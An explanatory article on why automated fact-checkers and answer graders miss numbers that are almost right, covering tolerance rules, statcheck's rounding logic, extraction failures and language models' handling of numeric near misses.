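# Why automated fact-checkers miss numbers that are almost right, and how to test for it

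## How an automated checker decides whether a number is right

Automated fact-checking uses software to compare a statement with evidence and judge whether the evidence supports it. People apply it to news articles, scientific papers and the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots. *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real-world claims about quantities, describes the usual pipeline, which detects the claims in a text, retrieves evidence for each and predicts a verdict. The program that predicts the verdict, called a verifier or checker, takes a claim and a piece of evidence and returns a label such as "true" or "false".

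That last job is more awkward with numbers than with most names, because a wrong number can be very close to the right one. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, gives the example of a language model that puts Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. Many readers would never notice the difference, and it isn't obvious that a checker would catch it, or even that it should.

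Suppose the evidence is a sentence giving a film's takings as "$24.9 million", and five claims give them as "24,900,000 dollars", "about $25 million", "$24.8 million", "more than $25 million" and "$249 million". The "more than" claim comes from a real failure. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained a language model on altered numbers, but it still treated "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million".

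### From text to verdict

An automated checker first has to find the number in the claim, which takes more than searching for digits. Aarnes and Setty use a tagger, a program that labels words by type, to pick out quantities such as counts, percentages and sums of money. For one test set they also discard digits that belong to a name, as in 5G or COVID-19. The value alone is not enough to check the claim. *CQE* (2023), which describes a program for extracting quantities, represents each one by a value, a unit, the concept it measures and a "change" marker: equal, approximate, more than or less than. Takings of "more than $25 million" become 25,000,000, dollars, takings, more than. A checker that drops the marker would test whether takings were $25 million, which is a different claim.

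Then the checker has to find the corresponding number in the evidence. The main test passages that Aarnes and Setty use have a median length of 535 words, so they can contain many numbers unrelated to the claim. Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *EQUATE*, built a rule-based checker that pairs numbers by unit. If the evidence mentions 7 US soldiers and four Iraqi policemen, the program compares only the 7 with a claim about soldiers. It treats two units as compatible when the words are identical, when a dictionary of word relations links them, or when one is a job or nationality and the other means "person". These rules can still pair numbers that should not be compared, such as two people injured in an attack and two people who carried it out, because both the values and the units match.

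Sometimes the evidence doesn't contain the number the checker needs for comparison, so the checker must compute it. In *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018) built AggChecker, a tool for checking articles that summarise a database. It translates a claim into a database query, runs the query, compares the result with the stated number and colours the passage according to how likely it is to be wrong. Because the translation step is unreliable, the tool typically tries tens of thousands of candidate queries for one newspaper article.

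Next, the checker puts both numbers in the same form and unit. It removes commas, turns "million" into a multiplication, and converts words into digits. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf library to convert the words. After this step, "24,900,000 dollars" and "$24.9 million" have the same value. Signs also need care. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an AI agent has reproduced the published results of cancer studies. It stores "decreased by 5%" as 5 and "the annual change was −5%" as −5, because a mix-up would make a correct result look badly wrong.

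Only now can the checker compare. Write s for the stated value and t for the true one, here the value in the evidence. The relative distance between them is

d = |s − t| / |t|

If the correct figure is $24.9 million, d for "$24.8 million" is 0.1 divided by 24.9, or about 0.4%, and d for "$249 million" is 900%. A near miss is a wrong value with a small d, but there is no agreed cutoff. Aarnes and Setty use the term for values up to 25% away, and their narrowest band runs from just above zero to 10%, so errors of 0.4% and 9% are grouped together. A result about near misses therefore means little unless it comes with the range of d it covers.

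Relative distance is undefined when t is zero, and it makes wrong dates look trivial, since 2019 in place of 2020 is an error of 0.05%. Liu and colleagues switch to absolute differences for years and ages for this sort of reason. Besides measuring the gap, the checker has to test the relation in the claim, such as the inequality in "more than $25 million."

In the last step, the verifier returns a verdict. Some verifiers return only true or false, while others have a third label for inconclusive evidence. A language model may also return text that the surrounding software can't read as a verdict. A verifier's coverage is the share of inputs on which it returns a usable verdict. An accuracy figure that leaves out the unusable answers can make a verifier with low coverage look better than it is.

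### Four kinds of verifier

The oldest approach is matching. A text matcher looks for the claim's characters in the evidence, so it does not match "24,900,000 dollars" with "$24.9 million". A numeric matcher extracts both values and compares them using an explicit rule. For example, under the grading rules of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that analyse data, 22245 matches 22245.00, but 0.12 does not match 0.125. Because the rule is explicit, anyone can work out in advance what it will accept.

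An entailment classifier is a model that takes two passages and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. It has no built-in rule about numbers, so how it handles them depends on what it learned from labelled examples, most of which may test differences in wording. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several verifiers, including MiniCheck, a newer model of a similar kind. MiniCheck is a fairly small language model that its developers trained further on about 35,000 examples, solely to decide whether a document supports a statement.

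Other checkers use embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The checker then computes the cosine of the angle between the claim's vector and the evidence's vector and treats a high value as support. This is a problem for checking numbers because two sentences about the same film's takings can be nearly identical except for the digits. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on choosing between answers that differed only in a number. Their average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Few people would rely on embeddings alone to check a number, but much of the search that supplies evidence to other verifiers uses them.

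The last kind is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. The user writes an instruction, pastes in the claim and the evidence, and asks for a label. The basic prompt in Aarnes and Setty tells the model to act as a professional fact-checker and answer true or false in a fixed format. It has no instructions on rounding, how much error "about" allows, or how to treat a bound, so the model has to decide these case by case.

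Checkers that combine language models with code are now common. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which two language-model extractors copy numbers out of a scientific paper and label the kind of check each one needs. Code keeps only the items on which both extractors agree, and fixed functions do the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also use a model to extract the value, unit and relation, and code to calculate the error. Such a system can still fail when the code compares numbers correctly, because the extraction step may produce the wrong number or omit a relation such as "more than".

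### How much room a true number has

All of this presupposes a definition of "right", and for numbers the definition has some give in it.

A checker can start with the precision a number implies. "$24.9 million" has one decimal place, so a reader should take it to mean anything from about $24.85 million to $24.95 million. Liu and colleagues build this in by allowing a difference of half a unit in the last reported place. Jo and colleagues count a claim as correct if some admissible rounding of the true value gives the stated one, and they allow rounding to any number of significant digits. If the true value is $24.9 million, "$25 million" is correct, and so is "$20 million", which is 20% off, because 24.9 to one significant digit is 20. "$24.8 million" is incorrect even though it is only 0.4% off, because no rounding of 24.9 produces it.

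That definition is reasonable for newspaper prose but unsafe for prescriptions. Solatorio has each application declare its own policy, which might be exact equality for drug doses, one decimal place for growth rates, and looser limits for journalism. The same number can pass or fail depending on the policy. Solatorio introduces 6% as an example of an error for Philippine growth, but later in the same paper 6% passes as verified under a policy that allows rounding to a whole number.

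Hedging words widen the margin. Ravichander and colleagues read "about" as plus or minus 2%, so "about $25 million" covers 24.5 to 25.5 million, which includes 24.9 million. Their list of hedges also contains "nearly" and "almost", and the program widens those in both directions too, although in ordinary English "nearly $25 million" means the true figure is below 25 million. Solatorio applies a tolerance only if the text contains a hedge, so a bare "$25 million" would pass only as a rounding.

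Bounds allow no such tolerance. If the source gives $24.9 million, "more than $25 million" is false, because even $24.95 million, the top of the range that the source's figure can stand for, is too low. Small mistakes in handling a bound cause errors at the boundary value. For example, the parser in Ravichander and colleagues' paper turns "fewer than 10 apples" into a range that includes 10. Exact counts are just as strict. If a crash killed 79 people, a report of 80 deaths is wrong, even though it is off by only 1.3%.

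For the film, the verdicts come out as follows.

| Claim | Relative distance | Verdict | Does it need a convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24,900,000 dollars" | 0 | True | Barely: only that the zeros are placeholders and assert no extra precision |
| "about $25 million" | 0.4% | True | Yes: how far "about" stretches |
| "$24.8 million" | 0.4% | False | Yes, a mild one: that an unhedged number counts to its last digit |
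| "more than $25 million" | 0.4% | False | No |
| "$249 million" | 900% | False | No |

Three of the claims contain a number that differs from the source's by exactly 0.1 million, but the correct verdict isn't the same for all three. A checker that judges claims only by how close the two numbers are will therefore get at least one of the three wrong, whatever threshold it uses.

### Scoring a checker

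That line is the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a verifier accepts from those it rejects. In a numeric matcher, the boundary can be read from the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as agreement. With a tolerance of 5%, the matcher accepts any figure between roughly $23.7 million and $26.1 million. A relative tolerance also allows a larger gap for larger numbers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) documents an answer checker with a tolerance of 0.01%, which accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. In a trained model, nobody chose the boundary, and the only way to locate it is to feed the model many values and record which ones it accepts.

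Two rates describe how well a boundary does its job:

recall = wrong numbers flagged / all wrong numbers

false alarm rate = correct numbers flagged / all correct numbers

Of the five claims about the film, two are correct and three are wrong. A text matcher that searches the evidence for each claim's exact figure finds no matches and flags all five claims, so its recall and false alarm rate are both 100%. A numeric matcher that ignores words such as "about" and "more than" can't classify all five correctly at any tolerance. With a 5% tolerance, it flags only "$249 million", which gives it no false alarms but a recall of one in three. With a 0.1% tolerance, its recall is 100%, but it also flags "about $25 million", one of the two correct claims.

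The matcher with the 5% tolerance had a recall of one in three because it caught the one gross error and neither of the near misses. If all three wrong claims had been tenfold errors, it would have scored 100%. A single recall figure therefore depends heavily on which errors the tester included, and a checker can score very well without being tested on an error of 0.4%.

A checker may catch fewer errors as they get smaller, depending on how it works. A plain tolerance rule misses every error inside the tolerance and catches every error outside it. Trained models have to be measured, and Aarnes and Setty found lower accuracy on altered values within 10% of the original than on those more than 100% away. The reasons are harder to determine. A model may fail to detect a small difference between two numbers, detect it but treat it as harmless rounding, or compare the values correctly but ignore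 words such as "more than" in the claim. In some cases the answer key is open to dispute. Seo and colleagues reviewed 14 fact-checking benchmarks and set aside 159 items as ambiguous, about a tenth of them because the verdict depended on numerical precision. For example, if a document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000, a verifier that accepts the statement is arguably not making an error.

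## Choosing a matching rule and a tolerance

The choice of tolerance in a numeric matcher can change a result a lot. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) scored a language model's answers to 50 financial calculations under two rules. The model got 6% with exact matching and 32% when any answer within 1% counted. The looser rule accepted 13 more answers, but we can't tell from the scores how many of those were good roundings and how many were mistakes.

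### Exact strings

The strictest rule compares characters:

accept if the text of s is identical to the text of t

This rule rejects every near miss, but it also rejects correct numbers in an unexpected format. Programmers usually strip out stray formatting before the comparison, but they rarely think of all of it.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin measured how often four programs that grade answers to maths problems reject correct ones. Xin took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a line break, so any rejection was a mistake and nobody had to judge it by hand. A program that cleans up the text and then compares strings accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Math-Verify, a library that parses the mathematics instead, accepted only 79.9% in one configuration and 53.8% in another. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93%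 of the mistakes in the first Math-Verify configuration and 74% in the second. Both configurations accepted one half as an answer but rejected it when it was followed by a full stop.

Xin also gave the programs wrong answers that were off by one. The string comparison and both Math-Verify configurations rejected all of them, whatever the size of the correct answer. The fourth program uses a tolerance, so it did not reject them all.

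### Absolute and relative tolerance

An absolute tolerance a allows the same gap everywhere:

accept if |s − t| ≤ a

A fixed tolerance suits years and ages, but it works badly for quantities that vary widely in size. A tolerance of $1 million is negligible for a national budget and larger than almost any salary.

A relative tolerance e grows with the true value:

accept if |s − t| ≤ e × |t|

One setting can then cover both salaries and budgets, which is why relative tolerances are so common. But the rule also fixes a size above which any given error becomes invisible. An error of k units passes when k ≤ e × |t|, and therefore whenever

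|t| ≥ k / e

| Relative tolerance | An error of 1 passes from | An error of 10 passes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 200 |

With a 5% tolerance, a checker would accept 21 deaths where the source has 20. Even a tolerance of 0.01%, which looks strict, would miss small errors in large counts.

The fourth program in Xin's audit has that setting, and its results match the formula exactly. It accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers where the correct answer was below 10,000, and all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate was 16%, but the rate would have been zero on school arithmetic with small answers and 100% on the populations of large cities.

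The program tries string equality, then the numeric comparison, then symbolic algebra, and accepts an answer that passes any one of them. The algebra could tell 10,001 from 10,000, but the numeric comparison comes first and accepts the answer because it is within the tolerance. Adding a strict test doesn't make the program any stricter, because an answer can still pass a more lenient one.

The tolerance is there for a reason. Without one, 0.33333 would not match one third. A whole-number answer has no such excuse, and a simple repair is to cap the relative tolerance with an absolute one:

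accept if |s − t| ≤ min(a, e × |t|)

Two different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so with a = 0.5 no wrong count can pass, however large it is.

Taking the larger of the two limits has the opposite effect. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) checks language models' chemistry answers against databases. For formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, it sets the limit at 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%. If meeting either limit is enough, the absolute limit is the looser one for every reference value below 0.6 electronvolts per atom. At a reference value of 0.2, it would allow an error of 75%. A floor like this is hard to avoid, because a purely relative tolerance shrinks to zero as the true value does, but whoever sets it should work out how large an error it allows for small values.

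### Tolerance from the reported precision

Both kinds of tolerance require someone to pick a number. A third rule, the half-unit allowance that Liu and colleagues use, takes it from the way the writer reported the figure. If s has m decimal places,

accept if |s − t| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−m)

For the film that took $24.9 million, the rule rejects "$24.8 million", which has a limit of $0.05 million, and accepts "$25 million", which has a limit of $0.5 million.

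The best-known program to use this idea is statcheck, which Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp wrote to find errors in psychology papers. Those papers report statistical tests in forms such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .04". The first number is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size, and the second is the test statistic. Together they determine the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, so statcheck can recalculate p and compare it with the printed value.

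A recalculated p-value can differ from a correct printed one because the printed statistic is itself rounded. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, an earlier study that looked for the same kind of error, gives the example "t(15) = 2.3; p = 0.034". Recalculating from exactly 2.3 gives .0362, but the original statistic could have been anything from 2.25 to 2.35. The correct p-value could therefore be anything from .033 to .040, so the printed .034 may well be right.

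The source code in Debian's *error_test.R*, a copy of one statcheck file that the Linux distribution Debian hosts, shows how the program handles this. For a positive statistic T with m decimals, it first finds the two ends of the range that T could stand for:

T − 0.5 × 10^(−m) and T + 0.5 × 10^(−m)

It computes a p-value for each end and rounds both to the precision of the printed p-value. If the paper gives an exact p-value, the program flags it only when it falls outside that range. A second file, Debian's *test-error.R*, contains the developers' test cases for this behaviour, which show that a digit or two can change the result.

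| Printed statistic | Could stand for | p-values that pass | p-values that statcheck flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | .02, .14 | none in the tests |
| t(28) = 2.2 | 2.15 to 2.25 | .03, .04 | .02, .08 |
| t(28) = 2.20 | 2.195 to 2.205 | .036, .037 | .03 |

In the top row, .02 and .14 are on opposite sides of .05, the usual threshold for significance, and both pass. Another test case is "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Recalculating from exactly 2.0 gives about .055, which is not significant, but the unrounded statistic could be as high as 2.05, which would give a value just below .05, so statcheck accepts the claim. This is right for a program that aims to flag only what cannot be true, but it makes the check more lenient for writers who report fewer digits, even when the paper's conclusion depends on the result being checked.

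Most software stores 2.20 and 2.2 as the same number. If a checker converts text to numbers before counting decimals, it loses the correct tolerance and would pass "t(28) = 2.20, p = .03", which is an error. The code in Debian's copy avoids this by keeping the number of decimals as a separate value.

The same reasoning applies to longer calculations. *Statistical heartburn*, a re-examination of four articles from a food research laboratory, recalculated test statistics from printed means and standard deviations. It shifted the rounded inputs to the ends of their possible ranges to compute upper and lower bounds, and treated a printed statistic as valid if it fell between them. Every rounded input widens the final range, so a check at the end of a long calculation may rarely catch a small error.

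A fact-checker also has to decide whether it is testing for consistency or for support. If the source is rounded too, the two figures are consistent whenever their ranges overlap:

|s − t| < 0.5 × 10^(−m_s) + 0.5 × 10^(−m_t)

where m_s and m_t are the decimals in the claim and in the source. A claim of "$24.94 million" is consistent with a source that gives $24.9 million. The source doesn't support it, though, because nothing in the source points to the 4. Statcheck needs the consistency test, since it is asking whether a paper's own numbers fit together. A program that checks claims against evidence should normally use the stricter rule and apply only the claim's own precision.

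Counts and years should be equal in value, rounded figures in prose need the precision rule, and long decimals from a computer need a small relative tolerance. Measured quantities sometimes have a published uncertainty, which is a better tolerance than any guess. Polat and colleagues do roughly this for physical constants. For constants with exact values by definition, they accept a shortened value but reject a changed digit. For measured constants, the limit is the published uncertainty or the change between the 2018 and 2022 official values, whichever is larger.

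### Errors that a smaller tolerance won't catch

Tightening the tolerance is the obvious way to make a checker miss fewer errors. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) shows how much this helps. The test uses the unaltered accounts of 43 large US companies and 1,942 versions with one altered figure each. The study's rule-based checker has no outside source, so it tests whether the accounts are internally consistent, using 15 relations such as "assets equal liabilities plus equity". It flags the accounts if any relation is off by more than the tolerance.

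| Tolerance | Recall | Recall lost compared with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% | – |
| 0.1% | 52.5% | 0.3 points |
| 1% | 38.6% | 14.2 points |
| 5% | 21.5% | 31.3 points |
| 10% | 13.0% | 39.8 points |
| 20% | 3.7% | 49.1 points |

At the tightest setting in this table, the checker still misses 47% of the errors, and the size of an error has almost no effect on whether it is missed. Panda found that at 0.01% the checker caught errors below 1% about as often as errors above 20%. Detection depended on which figure had changed, because the checker misses errors of any size in figures that no rule covers. It has rules for figures that must agree between two statements, such as net income, and caught all 738 errors in them. It caught only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of the errors in comparisons between years.

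The rest of the loss comes from the tolerance, and this part does depend on the size of the error. Raising the tolerance from 0.01% to 5% hides errors that the rules would otherwise have caught, starting with the smallest. The fall to 3.7% at a 20% tolerance is expected because most of the altered figures were between 0.5% and 20% off. If the test had used larger errors, the results at the bottom of the table would improve and those at the top would hardly change.

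People in finance have a reason to choose the tolerance in the 5% row. Auditors often use 5% as a first rule of thumb for whether a misstatement is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. But as Panda notes, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warns against relying on any numerical threshold alone. A simpler objection is that a checker with this tolerance never reports the smaller errors, so nobody can judge whether they matter, which is a separate question from whether the figure is wrong. In this test, the checker would have found about one error in five.

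The false alarm rate was zero at every tolerance, which makes 0.01% look like a free choice. It isn't, because the unaltered accounts satisfied the checker's 15 relations exactly by construction. Published accounts contain rounded figures, and rounded figures often don't add up. Three items of $300.4 million sum to $901.2 million, but in whole millions they appear as 300, 300 and 300 with a total of 901. That is a gap of 0.1% in a correct statement, and a tolerance of 0.01% would flag it. For a sum of n rounded items and a rounded total, the gap can be as large as

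(n + 1) / 2 rounding units

so here, too, a tolerance that follows from the reported precision is safer than a fixed percentage. Rounding also sets a limit on what anyone can detect. An error of 0.5% in a $100 million item is half a million dollars, and in accounts that use whole millions it may disappear altogether.

To cover unchecked figures, Panda extended the checker to 30 relations, which raised both recall and the false alarm rate to 100%. Some of the new rules hold only if the data are complete. One equated capital expenditure with cash spent on investing, but investing also includes acquisitions and the sale of investments, which the extracted data left out. On correct accounts, the two sides of that rule could differ by more than 1,000%. No tolerance can make such a rule useful, because a limit wide enough to stop the false alarms would also pass every error in the test.

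### Numbers that never reach the comparison

Checkers fail to extract many numbers, so they never apply a matching rule to them. According to its website, statcheck is 96.2% to 99.9% accurate, depending on the settings, but only on the results it extracts, which are about 60% of the relevant tests in typical psychology journals. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that in a validation study by statcheck's own developers, the program extracted 648 of 1,120 results, or 57.9%.

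Extraction puts a ceiling on recall. If errors are equally common among the results that a program extracts and those it doesn't,

overall recall = share extracted × recall on the extracted numbers

Even with flawless comparisons, statcheck could then have caught no more than about 58% of the errors in that validation set.

The losses mostly have mundane causes. Statcheck searches for text in the style of the American Psychological Association and usually can't find results in tables. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, ran the program on 187 short strings and found that it skips results with a semicolon in place of the comma, square brackets, a double space, or an effect size printed between the statistic and the p-value. It also skipped a string with a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, although neither can exceed 1. The typing mistakes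 that Statcheck is meant to find can therefore also stop it from detecting the result. Böschen wrote a competing extraction tool and picked the strings by hand, so the list shows which failures are possible but not how often they occur. The 58% figure is better evidence of the overall scale.

According to *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, converting a PDF to text can also delete signs such as "<" and "=", because some publishers insert them as images.

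A skipped number is easy to mistake for a correct one. Statcheck found no errors in the four articles that *Statistical heartburn* examined, but it could not identify most of their test statistics.

Li and Liu report a similar case in finance. Their detector compares summaries written by language models with the source text to find invented figures. It handles amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", separately from bare magnitudes, such as "3.3 billion". Two people labelled a sample of the summaries by hand. Of the 88 summaries that both said contained an invented currency amount, the detector missed 1. For bare magnitudes, it missed 34 of 73 (47%). All but two of those 34 summaries were of texts with no absolute figures, so any such magnitude had to be invented. The detector had reported a rate of 0% for every model on those texts, so anyone who saw only its results would have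 concluded that the problem didn't exist. The labelling may explain some of the gap between the detector and the annotators, who often disagreed with each other about whether to count the "3.3 billion" inside "USD 3.3 billion" a second time.

Extraction can also garble a number, which causes a false alarm. Böschen found that statcheck misreads "R2(12) = .3, p < .05", a plausible way to report model fit, as a chi-square test and flags it. In the physical constants test by Polat and colleagues, models gave correct values in scientific notation, such as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the checking program dropped the exponent. This caused about 23 of the roughly 29 "errors" it found.

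The mistake inflated the error count and also made the correction system that Polat and colleagues were testing look effective. The system asks a model to correct each flagged answer. The models often rewrote the same value in a form the program could read, and this was counted as a correction. Accuracy appeared to rise from 84% to 99%. After the researchers fixed the program and regraded everything, the figures were 95.0% and 95.7%, which is no real change. They found the problem only by checking the flagged constants line by line.

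A checker should therefore report "not checked" as a separate outcome. In Xin's audit, the cascade judged only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers, and it was right about all of those. It failed to read the rest. Its false alarm rate is 12.7% if the missing verdicts count as rejections, or zero if they are left out of the total.

### References on another basis

A checker can extract both numbers correctly, apply a sensible tolerance and still be wrong, because the reference measures something slightly different. The clearest case is the band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material. Polat and colleagues took their reference values from the Materials Project, a database of computed properties. The method used to compute them is known to underestimate band gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts compared with experiments, while language models tend to give the experimental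 values. The checker flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values.

Polat and colleagues solved this by letting an answer match either the computed or the experimental value, and the measured error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero. A wider tolerance would not have worked, because accepting a correct answer that is 2 electronvolts from the reference would take a limit larger than the whole band gap of silicon, which is about 1.1. For formation energy, the same change only lowered the rate from 33.7% to 31.3%. Computed and experimental formation energies differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, which is within the tolerance of 0.15, so most of the flagged answers really were wrong.

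A similar but smaller problem occurred with physical constants. Official tables list the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which is used to calculate a gas's entropy, at two different standard pressures. The reference used the value for the older standard pressure, so the checker marked models wrong for giving the modern value. The fix was to state the pressure in the reference, so the checker didn't need to accept both values.

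Stating the basis is the better fix where possible, because each extra reference value makes it more likely that a wrong number will match by accident. Statcheck has an optional setting with this weakness. Some researchers test for an effect in one direction only, which halves the p-value when the effect goes the way they predicted. By default, statcheck assumes a test in both directions, so it flags "t(28) = 2.20, p = .018", where the two-directional value is about .036. With the option on, statcheck searches the whole document for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds any of them, it accepts every result that would be consistent as a one-directional test. A single use of "directional" in the introduction is therefore enough for statcheck to accept a p-value that is half the correct size.

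## Why language models accept numbers that are almost right

A numeric matcher misses small errors because someone set its tolerance wide enough to accept them. Language models have no such setting, but they also miss small errors more often than large ones. Researchers have offered several explanations, including the way models store digits and the possibility that accepting a close number is a sensible inference about what the user wants. More than one explanation may be right, and some have much better evidence than others.

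### Too little sensitivity

Engineers usually call a classifier robust if small changes to the input leave its output alone. Write x for a claim together with its evidence, x′ for a slightly altered version, y for the correct verdict and f for the verifier's verdict. Robustness in the usual sense is

if y(x′) = y(x), then f(x′) = f(x)

A verifier that accepts "$24.9 million" but rejects "24,900,000 dollars" fails this test. It is too sensitive to a label-preserving edit, which changes the form of a number but not the truth of the claim. Changing "$24.9 million" to "$24.8 million" is a label-changing edit, and here a good verifier has to do the opposite:

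if y(x′) ≠ y(x), then f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A verifier that accepts both figures isn't sensitive enough.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reported both faults in image classifiers. In a collection of handwritten digits and another of photographs, the researchers could change what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training for robustness can make this insensitivity worse. Classifiers trained to ignore all changes below a certain size were easier to fool in this way than classifiers without that training.

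With numbers it is easy to see why. Suppose a developer trains a verifier to give the same verdict for every stated value s within a relative distance e of the true value t:

f(s) = f(t) whenever |s − t| ≤ e × |t|

The verifier should accept t, so it will also accept every wrong value with d ≤ e. Through training, it has acquired a tolerance that nobody specified. The developer can avoid this by requiring stable verdicts only under edits that don't change the correct label.

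The experiments used images, so they apply to text by analogy, and the analogy is weak in one respect. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, the standard formula for scoring a classifier's mistakes during training. But Aarnes and Setty trained their fact-checking models with the same formula, and the models learned to catch altered numbers once the training data contained some. For this task, the choice of training examples seems to matter more than the formula.

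The explanations for near misses predict different mistakes, at least in their pure forms. If the figure in the source is $24.9 million, all three claims below are false.

| What the verifier relies on | "$24.8 million" (0.4% off) | "$94.9 million" (281% off) | "more than $25 million" (0.4% off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A habit of confirming familiar-looking claims | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
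| Similar strings of digits | Accepts | Accepts | May reject |
| A coarse sense of size | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Approximate equality | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Leniency about small gaps | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

A coarse sense of size, approximate equality and leniency all lead to the same verdicts, so researchers can't distinguish them by recording verdicts alone. They have to look inside the model, read its written reasoning or change its instructions.

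### Shared words

The sentences "The film grossed $24.8 million" and "The film grossed $24.9 million" differ by one character. A verifier that relies on overall similarity will barely distinguish them.

Tests on embeddings show that the words around a number make it harder to distinguish from other numbers. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholding that were identical except for a number from 1 to 1,000, and compared the vectors of neighbouring sentences. The cosine similarities were close to 1, the maximum, and were higher than for the same numbers without a sentence around them. Most models also did better when the researchers stripped the context from their test questions, so that "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" became "Which number is above 200?"

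*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a system that uses embeddings to check whether a computer has honestly reported a language model's answer. The system runs the same question again, usually several times, and measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the reported answer and each new one. It accepts the reported answer if the median distance is at most 0.608, the threshold that best separated repeated answers to one question from answers to different questions.

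One fabricated answer reversed the order and the dates of two Civil War battles, a bigger error than a slightly wrong number. Its distance from a correct answer was still only 0.115. Honest answers to the same question were typically 0.088 apart, and answers to unrelated questions were about 0.967 apart. The distance mainly reflects whether two texts are about the same thing, and both answers were about the same battles.

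The system accepted 27 of 29 confident but false answers of this kind when it ran each question five more times. Extra runs don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of a distance that is already below the threshold. Alimoğlu also tried a stricter limit based on how much the new answers differed from each other. This limit caught 19 of the 29, but the reversed battles still passed.

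By contrast, a language model acting as a judge reads the claim and the evidence together and can compare individual words, so it doesn't have to average the number in with the rest of the text. The evidence that surface overlap misleads such models is indirect. In one test on Spanish claims, Aarnes and Setty made percentages negative, for example changing 5% to −5%, which barely alters the text. A model without special training accepted most of the altered claims on which it gave a usable verdict, and they attributed this to surface overlap.

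But the models' written reasoning on similar English claims points to another cause. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty found that models often detected the minus sign but dismissed it as a misplaced hyphen.

Word overlap also can't explain why small errors are harder to catch than large ones, because "$94.9 million" shares as many words with the evidence as "$24.8 million" does.

### How models store numbers

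Perhaps the model can't tell the two numbers apart. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the split can cut a number into parts. Deng and colleagues give the example of "1,100", which may become "1", "," and "100". The model represents each token with a learned vector. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) argues that these vectors are a poor guide to size because the model learns them from the texts in which the tokens appear, without direct information about their values. It asks how often a model would have to see "153" to know how it differs from "154".

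Some of the results from Deng and colleagues fit this account. The embedding models they tested were right 62% of the time on numbers such as 0.8 but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on four-digit whole numbers. Accuracy fell as the number of significant figures rose. But when they wrote the numbers out in words, which tokenizers can handle with ordinary vocabulary, most models improved only slightly. Numbers that appear often in training text were also no easier than rare ones. So digit splitting is at most part of the problem.

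Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, removed the splitting altogether. They used the whole numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the six models they tested, and asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair. They then compared the ratings with two kinds of distance. The first was edit distance, the number of characters one has to change to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are only one edit apart. The second was numerical:

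distance = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny constant that lets the formula handle zero. When the stated value is below the true one, the result equals the relative distance d. A near miss gives a result close to 0 whether the figures are in the hundreds or the billions.

Numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. The models' ratings therefore reflected both how close the numbers were in value and how similarly they were written. Telling a model to treat the figures as integers reduced the influence of their written form but didn't remove it.

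To test whether the mixture affects decisions, Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when they needed about 785. The right choice is 791, but 685 looks more like 785. Llama-3.1-8b, a small model, chose the lookalike in 37% of such cases and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47% and 0.4%. This is good evidence that how a number is written can mislead a model, but also that the problem had nearly vanished in GPT-4o, the best of the six models, which dates from 2024.

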